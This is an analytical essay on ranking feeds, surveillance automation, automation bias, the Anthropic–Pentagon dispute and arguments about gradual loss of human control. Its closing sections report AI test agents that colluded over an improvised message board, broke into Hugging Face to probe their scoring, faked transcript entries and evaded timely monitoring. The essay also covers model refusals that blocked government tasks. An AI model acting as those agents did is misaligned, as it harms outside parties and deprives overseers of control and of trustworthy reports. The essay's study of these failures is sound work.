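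People who write posts also respond to ranking. Suppose politicians notice that insults reach more readers and start writing more of them. Volunteers with a chronological feed will then see more insults, and so will the control group. Researchers could find no difference between the groups even if the algorithm had made politics much nastier for everybody. Stray and colleagues expect their alternative rankings to do more if a whole platform adopts them, partly because writers would have a reason to change what they post.

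The hidden effect isn't necessarily large. American polarisation had been rising for decades before social media, and some other countries with the same platforms haven't become more polarised. Cable television and talk radio also carry a lot of partisan material.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement (2026)* uses a model to estimate what would happen if every user got a chronological feed. In the simulation, each user makes 1.5 fewer retweets on average, but engagement rises in about a third of the months. The model spreads users' attention more evenly over the accounts they already follow. It predicts retweets rather than opinions, so it can't show whether a platform-wide change would make people less hostile.

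Access to the platforms limits all of this work. Researchers who cooperate with a company get large samples and detailed records but depend on what it chooses to share. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that relying on a platform's own categories makes findings hard to replicate, and criticises the joint studies for not mentioning the break-glass measures. Independent researchers avoid that dependence but get smaller samples. They also can't see posts that the platform never sent to the user's browser, and the company may change its ranking during a study without telling them.

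### From a small average to a number of people

An average change of 0.027 standard deviations, as in Stray and colleagues' experiment, sounds negligible. Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* put the number of American adults using Facebook each month in late 2020 at around 231 million. Suppose that polarisation scores among all these people follow a bell curve, and that a new ranking lowers everyone's score by 0.027 standard deviations. The number of people who drop below any given score is then roughly

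$$\text{people}\approx N\times\varphi(z)\times d$$

Here $N$ is the number of users, $d$ is the size of the change, and $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the bell curve at score $z$. The height is about 0.40 at the middle of the curve, so about 2.5 million people would move from the more polarised half of users to the less polarised half. It is about 0.10 at the score that only the most polarised 5% exceed, so about 640,000 people would leave that group.

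Most of these people would hardly notice, since they would have moved only from just above the line to just below it. But the same average could also result if 2.7% of users changed by a full standard deviation and everyone else stayed the same, in which case about 6.2 million people would have changed a great deal.

The calculation also assumes that the result for paid volunteers on computers holds for everyone on Facebook. The experiment covered three platforms in 2024 and 2025, and Democrats made up a larger share of its participants than of Americans in general. So these figures illustrate how a small average effect can involve millions of people, but they aren't a forecast of what a real change would do.

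### Influence and control

A system influences people if they would have thought or acted differently without it. Control also requires that someone, or the system itself, can choose the result and reliably bring it about.

X's conservative tilt illustrates the difference. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter (2021)* found that the algorithm favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of seven countries, using as a comparison group nearly two million daily users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed for years. That was before Elon Musk bought the company, which he did the year before Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 experiment. The 2021 paper did not establish the cause of the tilt. It may have emerged from what users clicked on, without anyone choosing it, and Musk's staff may also have strengthened it later. The 2023 experiment can't be used to separate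 these explanations, although only the second would mean that the owner was steering opinion on purpose.

The evidence that companies control what people see is much stronger. Facebook made its 63 emergency changes within a short period and later withdrew them, which some employees said was for the sake of growth. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook (2026)* examines three other changes to Facebook's ranking, made before and after these, and finds that such a change can have an immediate, very large and lasting effect on how much of people's feeds is political.

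Controlling what people think is harder. Piccardi and colleagues come closest to showing that someone can do it outside a laboratory, because they set out to make people warmer or colder towards their political opponents and succeeded in both directions. But they moved the average by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale, and couldn't choose which participants would change.

The owner of a large platform could have some power over a collective result, such as an election, with almost no power over any particular voter. If Facebook had shown its 2010 voting reminder only to people who supported one party, most of the extra votes would have gone to that party, and a few thousand votes can decide a close race. Yet about 999 in every 1,000 recipients would have acted the same without the reminder.

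None of these trials tested Russell's idea that a system might learn to change its users. X's algorithm led people to follow new accounts and use the site more, but it may only have shown them accounts that already suited their tastes. To tell the difference, researchers would need to see both what the system had learned to predict and how its users had changed, and X hasn't given outsiders the records they would need.

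## Which decisions machines make without a person

Between a feed that no employee checks and an intercepted email that an analyst reads lie several degrees of automation, which engineers have long ranked. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. A shorter scale is enough for the systems that companies and governments use on people:

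1. The machine *sorts*. It puts material in order, and a person decides what to do with it.
2. The machine *recommends*. It singles out a person or an action, and nothing happens until somebody agrees.
3. The machine *acts unless stopped*. The American Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a mode in which it fires at incoming missiles unless its crew intervenes.
4. The machine *acts alone*. Nobody reviews the individual decision beforehand, although people may be able to reverse it.

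A higher place on this scale doesn't mean more harm. A spam filter acts alone and seldom hurts anyone, while police may arrest an innocent man on a machine's recommendation. Acting alone also doesn't amount to autonomous control, since the filter's owner can switch it off.

| System | What it does | Place on the scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKYNET (US) | Scores phone users as possible couriers | Sorts or recommends | Leaked slides |
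| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (China) | Flags people for police to investigate | Recommends | A police app's code, leaked documents |
| Lavender (Israel) | Scores people as suspected militants | Recommends | Unnamed officers, whom the army contradicts |
| TURBINE (US) | Runs spying software on many computers | Acts alone on tasks people set | Leaked documents |
| MonsterMind (US) | Strikes back at cyberattacks | Acts alone, if it exists | Edward Snowden's account |
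| Social media feeds | Choose and order posts | Act alone | Published code, company documents |
| Removal of fake accounts | Closes accounts | Acts alone | Company figures |

### SKYNET and the arithmetic of rare suspects

In 2015 The Intercept published NSA slides about SKYNET, a program that searched for al-Qaeda couriers among phone users in Pakistan. It used metadata such as where a phone had been, whom its owner called and how often the owner switched it off. A machine-learning program compared these patterns with those of known couriers and gave each phone a score.

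The technology site Ars Technica examined the slides in 2016 and reported that the NSA had data on 55 million phone users but only seven known couriers to learn from. The agency trained the program on six of them and tested whether it could pick out the seventh from 100,000 phone users chosen at random.

With the threshold set so that the program missed half of the real couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18% of everyone else. That sounds very accurate. But suppose Pakistan had 2,000 couriers, a number invented for this example. The program would find 1,000 of them, and the number of other people it flagged would be

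$$(55{,}000{,}000-2{,}000)\times 0.0018\approx 99{,}000$$

Only about 1% of the people on the list would be couriers. The slides also described a better version with a false alarm rate of 0.008%, which would flag about 4,400 innocent people and be right about 19% of the time. The result depends heavily on how many couriers there really are:

| Real couriers (assumed) | Correct flags at 0.18% | Correct flags at 0.008% |
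|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 19% |
| 20,000 | 9% | 69% |

The error rates are uncertain too. In a sample of 100,000 people, 0.008% is eight people, and seven couriers are far too few to measure how many the program would miss. Patrick Ball, a statistician who works on human rights cases, told Ars Technica that the results would be worthless if the NSA had trained and tested the program on the same records.

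One high scorer was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A journalist who travels to meet militants and calls people who know them produces metadata much like a courier's, and the metadata doesn't show the reason for the trips and calls.

A list that is right 1% of the time can still be useful to an analyst. In the example, a random phone user has a one in 27,500 chance of being a courier, so someone on the list is 275 times as likely to be one. But the list would be a terrible basis for a drone strike. Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." So phone records contributed to strikes, but no published document shows that SKYNET's scores alone triggered one.

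### Hacking without operators

In 2014 The Intercept described an NSA system called TURBINE, also from leaked documents. The NSA had secretly installed spying programs, called implants, on computers abroad, and its staff complained that relying on human operators limited how many it could run. TURBINE managed implants in groups, so an operator could ask for a kind of information without handling the details on each computer.

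According to the documents, the NSA had gone from fewer than 200 implants in 2004 to tens of thousands, and it designed TURBINE to handle millions. That capacity isn't evidence that the NSA infected millions of computers, and the agency said reports that it had were inaccurate. The documents are good evidence that the agency wanted to take people out of routine steps, but they don't show that TURBINE chose whom to spy on.

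Edward Snowden told *WIRED* in 2014 that the NSA was working on a system called MonsterMind, which would detect a cyberattack in internet traffic, block it, and strike back without anyone's approval. He objected that attackers often work through other people's computers, so an automatic counterattack might hit a hospital in an uninvolved country. Snowden was right about many other programmes, but nobody has published a document describing this one, and the NSA hasn't confirmed it.

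### Xinjiang and Gaza

For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police in Xinjiang used with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform gathers records from checkpoints, cameras and officials' visits to people's homes. It alerts police to behaviour such as using an unusual amount of electricity or driving a car registered to someone else. An officer then investigates and reports back through the app.

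Much of this seems to run on simple rules people wrote rather than patterns a machine learned. The code is strong evidence of the tasks the app gives police, but not of how officers decide. Later in 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked bulletin covering one week in June 2017. According to the bulletin, the platform had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, and officials had sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for its detention camps. China called the leaked documents fabricated.

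If the bulletin is genuine, about two-thirds of the people the machine flagged were detained within days. Officials may have accepted its suggestions without thinking, but the government wanted mass detentions, so they may instead have agreed with the list because it fit the policy they were carrying out.

The dispute over Lavender is about how well people checked its output. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 and at its peak had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred, found the system right about 90% of the time, and got permission to use its lists widely. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

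If the 90% figure applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it weren't militants. Checking that a target was a man would have caught only the errors involving women.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who might be one. It said analysts used a database to cross-reference intelligence and had to examine each target independently. The officers who gave a different account had direct experience, and their accounts broadly agree with each other, but outsiders can't check them against the army's records. Both the army and the officers say a person approved the strikes.

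### When approval becomes a formality

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each case can get through 1,440 in an eight-hour shift. If a proper check takes an hour, he can do eight. An army that wants 1,440 decisions a day must then either use 180 officers or accept shorter checks. With too few officers, the workload leaves them no time to think, even if nobody orders them to stop thinking.

People also defer to machines when they do have time. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, these students missed it about 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed such events about 3% of the time. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65% of cases,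 even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

Experts do better, but still not well enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
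|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Military training can encourage the same habit. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, so its American crew shot the plane down, killing both men aboard. The British inquiry noted that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system.

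People don't always defer to machines, though. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that when Kentucky required judges to consider a computed risk score before setting bail, the judges changed their decisions at first but later drifted back to their old habits. Judges have high status and experience to rely on. An officer who clears a suspect against a machine's advice may be blamed if the suspect later attacks someone, and he is less likely to be blamed if he agreed with the machine. Wiener's "gadget worshipers" welcomed that protection from blame.

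Approval rates are a poor measure of whether a human check works. If 990 of a machine's 1,000 recommendations are right, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, and a reviewer who approves everything without looking approves 100%. To tell the two apart, an agency has to plant mistakes and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray displays. None of the published material on Lavender or the Chinese platform includes such a test.

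### Companies that act first and review later

Companies let software make more decisions without a person than government agencies are known to. Their software ranks posts and closes accounts. Facebook said it disabled 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, most of them within minutes of being created. No workforce could review that many, and most of the accounts had no real user who would object to the closure.

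YouTube gave software harder judgments to make early in the Covid pandemic, when it sent many reviewers home and let the software remove more videos without human review. It removed about 11 million videos between April and June 2020, roughly twice the usual number. YouTube reinstated about half of the videos whose removal was appealed, up from about a quarter in the previous three months. It had knowingly accepted more mistakes to keep harmful videos off the site, and later that year it gave some of the work back to reviewers.

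Human review doesn't guarantee that a machine's mistake will be corrected. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures as possible child abuse. Google closed his account, and he lost his email, contacts and photos. The company says its staff review such cases, so a person probably confirmed the software's decision. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account.

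### Owners who overrule the ranking

Owners can get exceptions much faster. During the Super Bowl in February 2023, a post by President Biden reached about 29 million views on Twitter, while a similar one by Elon Musk reached about 9 million. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, Musk's cousin summoned engineers in the middle of the night, and about 80 people worked on the problem. They reportedly multiplied the score of Musk's posts by 1,000, and his posts then filled many users' feeds.

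Musk called the report bogus and blamed a disgruntled former employee. The next month, readers found a label for his posts in Twitter's code. The label shows that the company tracked his posts separately, but not that it boosted them. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, media researchers in Australia, found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after 13 July 2024. Musk endorsed Donald Trump that day, after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally, so public interest alone might explain much of the rise.

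Better evidence of overrides comes from other companies. *Forbes* reported in January 2023 that TikTok's staff could "heat" a video, pushing it into people's feeds until it reached a chosen number of views. According to internal documents, heated videos made up 1–2% of daily views, and TikTok confirmed the practice. At Facebook, a programme called XCheck protected celebrities and politicians from the automatic enforcement applied to other users. It covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, according to documents the *Wall Street Journal* published. Facebook also made emergency changes around the 2020 election that altered the ranking for everyone.

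In all these cases, the machine acted alone until someone with enough authority disliked the result and intervened. This is strong evidence that someone can control what feeds show. But someone must notice a video before heating it, or a celebrity before exempting them, and TikTok's staff left about 98% of views to the software.

### General-purpose models in government

SKYNET did one job, but governments now also use language models that can summarise reports, translate messages and write code. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026 the terms of use allowed its use for analysing foreign intelligence and in offensive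 cyber operations.

How much these models decide is mostly secret. During the 2026 conflict with Iran, the US military confirmed that it used advanced AI tools and said humans made the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*). By the military's account, the tools sorted information or made recommendations. The public doesn't know how long the humans spent on each decision or how often they disagreed with the software.

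Analysts have time to open only some of the messages that surveillance agencies store, but a language model could read and summarise all of them. Under James Clapper's 2013 definition of "collected", an agency still wouldn't have collected a message until a person opened it.

### Anthropic's two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also said that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended.

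Only the limit on weapons concerns how much a machine may do without a person. Under it, Claude could help analysts study a target but couldn't choose and attack one on its own. The limit on surveillance would apply even if a person approved every step.

The Pentagon replied that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation worsened the conflict. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and the conflict reached a crisis after Anthropic raised concerns about it. Amodei said publicly that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

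On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms or he would declare it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon gave its own staff 180 days to remove them, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

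### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company. The law before her covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit this description. She also held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond first.

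Lin found that the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means, and the monitoring software in Claude Gov couldn't block requests. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also thought it was inconsistent to call a company a danger to national security days after proposing to treat it as essential.

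On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse tasks, however good its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

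Henderson thought this stretched the word "manipulate" too far. In her view, Congress meant deceptive or subversive interference, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. At the May hearing, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

The two rulings are compatible on the definition of a supply chain risk, because the laws define it differently. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The rulings are harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Lin found that it wanted to make an example of a critic, whereas the majority in Washington found that it excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. This may be partly because Lin also reviewed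 orders that barred Anthropic from other agencies and from unrelated business with defence contractors, while the Washington case was only about the Pentagon's own supply chain.

The courts also emphasised different ways of limiting a model. A contract can forbid the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance, but it can't stop an officer from typing the request. Training can make the model refuse, and then no person at Anthropic or the Pentagon has decided on that request. The appeals court noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked government users' tasks more than once. According to PJ Media, these included threat assessments and work with intercepted descriptions of violence. In one incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff were using the ordinary commercial version, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

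Anthropic and the Pentagon both feared a model acting on its own. Anthropic worried that it would pick the wrong target, and the Pentagon worried that it would refuse to work in the middle of an operation. The appeals court said the president and the defence secretary must weigh these dangers. It didn't rule on whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance would be lawful or wise.

The America First Policy Institute, which sides with the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold or restrict essential technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Anthropic answers that the court's reading could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. This objection is serious because all software makers decide what their products won't do. The Pentagon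 can reply that few products refuse requests in ways their users can't predict.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

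The Pentagon is replacing Anthropic without waiting for the court to rule. Its chief technology officer said in June that it was about two-thirds of the way through moving to other suppliers, MeriTalk reports, with models from OpenAI and Google going onto classified networks. In February, Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none had ever raised such concerns. If they still have none, the Pentagon can get a model without either of Anthropic's limits whichever way the court rules.

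## Whether these systems lead on to a loss of human control

Claude can refuse a task, write code and work through a problem in many steps, none of which Google's ranking or the NSA's filters can do. Anyone who calls these older systems an early form of machine rule therefore has to explain how they connect to software like Claude. The phrase "early form" can mean at least three things.

A glider was an early form of the aeroplane because it flew on the same principle, but less well. The Wright brothers' bicycle shop gave them money, tools and skills, but the bicycle was not an early form of the aeroplane. A weathercock has wings and turns in the wind, but it only looks like something that flies.

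Feeds and surveillance systems might already be failing, on a smaller scale, in the same way as a later system that escapes human control. They might instead be building up the data, computing power and habits of deference that such a system will use. Or they might only resemble it. If the failure is the same, learning to correct a feed is good practice for correcting the later system. If feeds only lay the groundwork, limiting what companies collect would help more. If they merely resemble the later system, even perfecting Facebook's feed would not reduce the later danger.

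### Getting what people can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how people might lose control without any sudden takeover. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gives the example of a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice. It can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the society he wants is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning can try an enormous number of strategies, so it widens the gap between these two kinds of goal. From there the argument goes roughly like this:

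1. Companies and governments already pursue figures that stand in for what people want, such as profit or reported crime.
2. Machine learning makes them much better at improving the figures. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing it, but also by discouraging people from reporting it.
3. For a while people notice the gap, choose better figures and ban the worst tricks.
4. The whole arrangement becomes too complex for people to correct unaided, so they hand that job to machines too, and those machines also pursue something measurable.
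5. Any large attempt at reform then runs into opposition from millions of systems that are pursuing simple goals.

Christiano doubted that there would be a moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong, since many people would be getting richer.

The first three steps describe social media feeds quite well. X weighted replies as a proxy for something its staff wanted, perhaps conversation, and Pinterest's engineers noticed when a penalty drove people away. But the evidence doesn't show feeds reaching the last two steps, which would make this a loss of control. Staff still choose the objectives and can change them.

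The second half of Christiano's essay is about programs that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a program that sought influence would perform well to get it, much as a corrupt official might work hard until he is promoted. Testing for good behaviour wouldn't necessarily weed it out. If enough such programs ran the economy and the army, a war or a cyberattack might set off many failures at once, or a general's order might have no effect. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such programs. They would have to understand the world well enough to adapt their behaviour to a goal, which is far more than a feed needs to do.

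In a discussion below the essay, Christiano wrote that people would probably avoid catastrophe, and that the period of badly chosen measures might be short, perhaps too short for an onlooker to pay it much attention. Carl Shulman, another researcher, thought any halfway state would be unstable. He expected that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and to undo things like Facebook's pursuit of clicks, while people who had lost the power to undo such things would soon lose nearly all control of the future. On either view, people could lose control without first living through a long era of manipulative feeds.

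### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to educate them and keep their support. Governments that live on oil revenue need their taxpayers less and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that machines could put every government in that position by doing most of the work.

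This argument applies well to intelligence agencies, where insiders revealed both the bulk phone-records programme and the FBI's participants filter. An agency that replaced most of its staff with software would have fewer people who could refuse an order or talk to a journalist, even if the software followed every rule. TURBINE was a small step in this direction, since the NSA designed it to need fewer operators.

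Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to cause much of the further loss of human control, because a firm or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't. They also expect people to stop learning skills that machines seem likely to take over. Suppose a benefits office with 500 caseworkers buys software to decide claims. It dismisses nobody but stops hiring, and a tenth of the remaining staff leave each year. After five years it has about 295 caseworkers, fewer than the 300 it would need to keep up without the software.

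| Years since the purchase | Caseworkers left | Could the office manage without the software? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | Yes |
| 4 | 328 | Yes |
| 5 | 295 | No |
| 10 | 174 | No |

In the fifth year, the office loses the ability to switch the software off, although nobody decided to give that up. The software hasn't resisted anyone or become any cleverer.

Kulveit and colleagues make the best argument that ordinary automation can lead to a loss of control, but today's ranking systems play only a small part in it. They say that product recommendation, trading and logistics software already makes some choices for people, while individual humans still guide most economic activity. Workers in the United States have received around 60% of national output for over a century, so by that measure the loss of control hadn't visibly begun when the paper came out. They give ranking a larger role in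 culture, saying that recommendation algorithms have already made material more addictive and that creators tailor their work to what the algorithms promote. Those changes are real, but the trials of working feeds found only small effects on what people think.

### Collapse without a ruler

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the study of user tampering, distinguishes two routes to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A *decisive* catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. An *accumulative* catastrophe occurs when many smaller harms weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this second route to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

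Kasirzadeh sets her illustration in 2040. AI assistants built into recommender systems put steady pressure on people's opinions, cheap household devices let criminals attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments of every kind watch their citizens, and she names PRISM and China's social credit system as early warning signs.

The scenario is a thought experiment, so it can show how such harms might combine but not how likely that is. It also ends with society collapsing, which doesn't have to leave a machine in charge. PRISM could therefore contribute to such a catastrophe without being an early form of machine control.

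*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats gradual loss of control as a separate kind of risk, and stresses that it comes from many AI systems rather than one. If that is right, shutting down any one system would not stop it. The paper focuses instead on how society adopts AI and whether people who lose their work can still meet their basic needs.

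### Why a feed may be the wrong place to look

The argument that ranking systems don't lead on to a loss of human control begins with what those systems can do. In a well-known thought experiment that Kasirzadeh retells, a superintelligent machine is told to make as many paperclips as possible. It realises that it can't make any once somebody switches it off, so it gets rid of the people who might. To do that, a machine has to know that it can be switched off, make a plan and have some way to carry it out.

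X's feed has none of these. Even YouTube's system, which looks a few days ahead, can only choose which videos to show. If X's engineers cut the weight on replies, the feed produces a new order, because it was trained to predict users' responses, not engineers' actions. The NSA's courier-finding program also couldn't have tapped another phone to improve its scores.

Kasirzadeh notes that the debate about sudden catastrophe has centred on agents, meaning systems that choose actions in an environment. On this view, people who worry about losing control should watch general-purpose agents and treat feeds as an ordinary regulatory problem.

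This is a strong objection to the claim that feeds are a small instance of the paperclip machine's failure. It is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because the benefits office lost its ability to switch off a program that never made a plan. It also doesn't apply to the claim about groundwork, since a company can replace a simple system with a more capable one and keep the same users, data and authority. X already uses a model derived from Grok in its feed, although so far only to help rank posts.

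### Would people push back?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out society's response. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he examines the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, and finds that they contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In these accounts, societies slide towards disaster without organised opposition, as if technology developed by its own logic and people merely put up with it. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

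Jedlička adds that people react to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. A rumour that a sound bank is failing can ruin it, because customers rush to withdraw their money. In the same way, fear of powerful AI could cause serious conflict before any such system exists. He calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity".

The objection is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and citizens in her account resist surveillance, though governments respond by watching them more. Kulveit and colleagues also ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the money on influencing laws and opinion. Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a state taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, those people depend more on the state, while the state depends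 less on them.

These answers explain how resistance could fail, but not why it would usually fail. Resistance to today's systems has had mixed results. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records, but Google's rivals were still waiting for its data months after a judge ordered the company to share it. So Jedlička is right that a forecast that ignores opposition leaves out something important, although opposition can be too slow to matter.

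### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a language model that ran code while working on a task over many steps. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet.

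METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had improvised a message board and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack.

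Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found another way to work out the answers, but they wrongly expected the scoring program to check their method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

The attack happened because people had set a number for the agents to increase, and the agents pursued it in a way nobody wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) compares this to an older program that learned to go round collecting targets in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In that respect, the agents failed in the same way as a feed that promotes provocative remarks because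 people reply to them.

What the agents could do about their objective was very different:

| | Social media feed | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Choosing and ordering items | Writing and running code, using other software |
| Work with other systems | Only as its engineers arranged it | Shared out jobs on an improvised message board |
| Reach beyond the task | None known | Entered outside companies' systems |
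| Treatment of its own records | None known | Faked entries in some of its transcripts |

METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Some agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on with it.

The OpenAI incident happened in a test with reduced safeguards, and an unreleased research model did most of the damage, so it isn't evidence that products on sale behave this way. But Anthropic reported a similar problem at the end of July, when it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

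Some companies that build general-purpose models also own the older systems. Google, for instance, has both its search engine and Gemini. But OpenAI and Anthropic didn't grow out of a search engine or a social network, so records like Google's may help a company build agents but aren't necessary.

### Could OpenAI switch its agents off?

OpenAI was able to contain suspicious activity by its AI agents, but it took 23 days from the June alert. OpenAI's technical report says that a monitoring tool raised that alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents in a security test that were using an improvised message board, and advised that the test didn't have to stop. The agents then overloaded an internal service that supplied them with software, and OpenAI took it offline on 5 July. Tests resumed two days later, and by the following day other agents had built a new message board. OpenAI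 noticed more suspicious activity on 19 July and contained it on 20 July.

The delay came from human judgment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. Once the company understood what was happening, it could stop the tests and quarantine the model. It delayed some training, but says customers noticed nothing. This was a serious failure of supervision, but still some way from autonomous control.

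Other details fit Christiano's warnings better. METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI plans to rely more on automated monitoring because its safeguards have to work as fast as the agents do. In both cases people need machines to check other machines, and Christiano thought this was the point at which people would start to lose the ability to correct them.

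In 2019, Christiano feared that people wouldn't respond until they got a clear "warning shot". OpenAI described the attack as a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, agreed in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added that the attack might be the last such warning.

### Evidence that would separate the claims

The most useful thing to know about any of these systems is whether its operators can still switch it off without unacceptable losses, which they can find out by trying. When Facebook replaced the ranked feed for volunteers, they spent less time on the site. The NSA gave up phone records that had been nearly useless, but the government warned against suspending the agency's automated searches of Section 702 messages. The benefits office could have protected itself by working without its software for a week each year and hiring more staff when the backlog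 grew too long.

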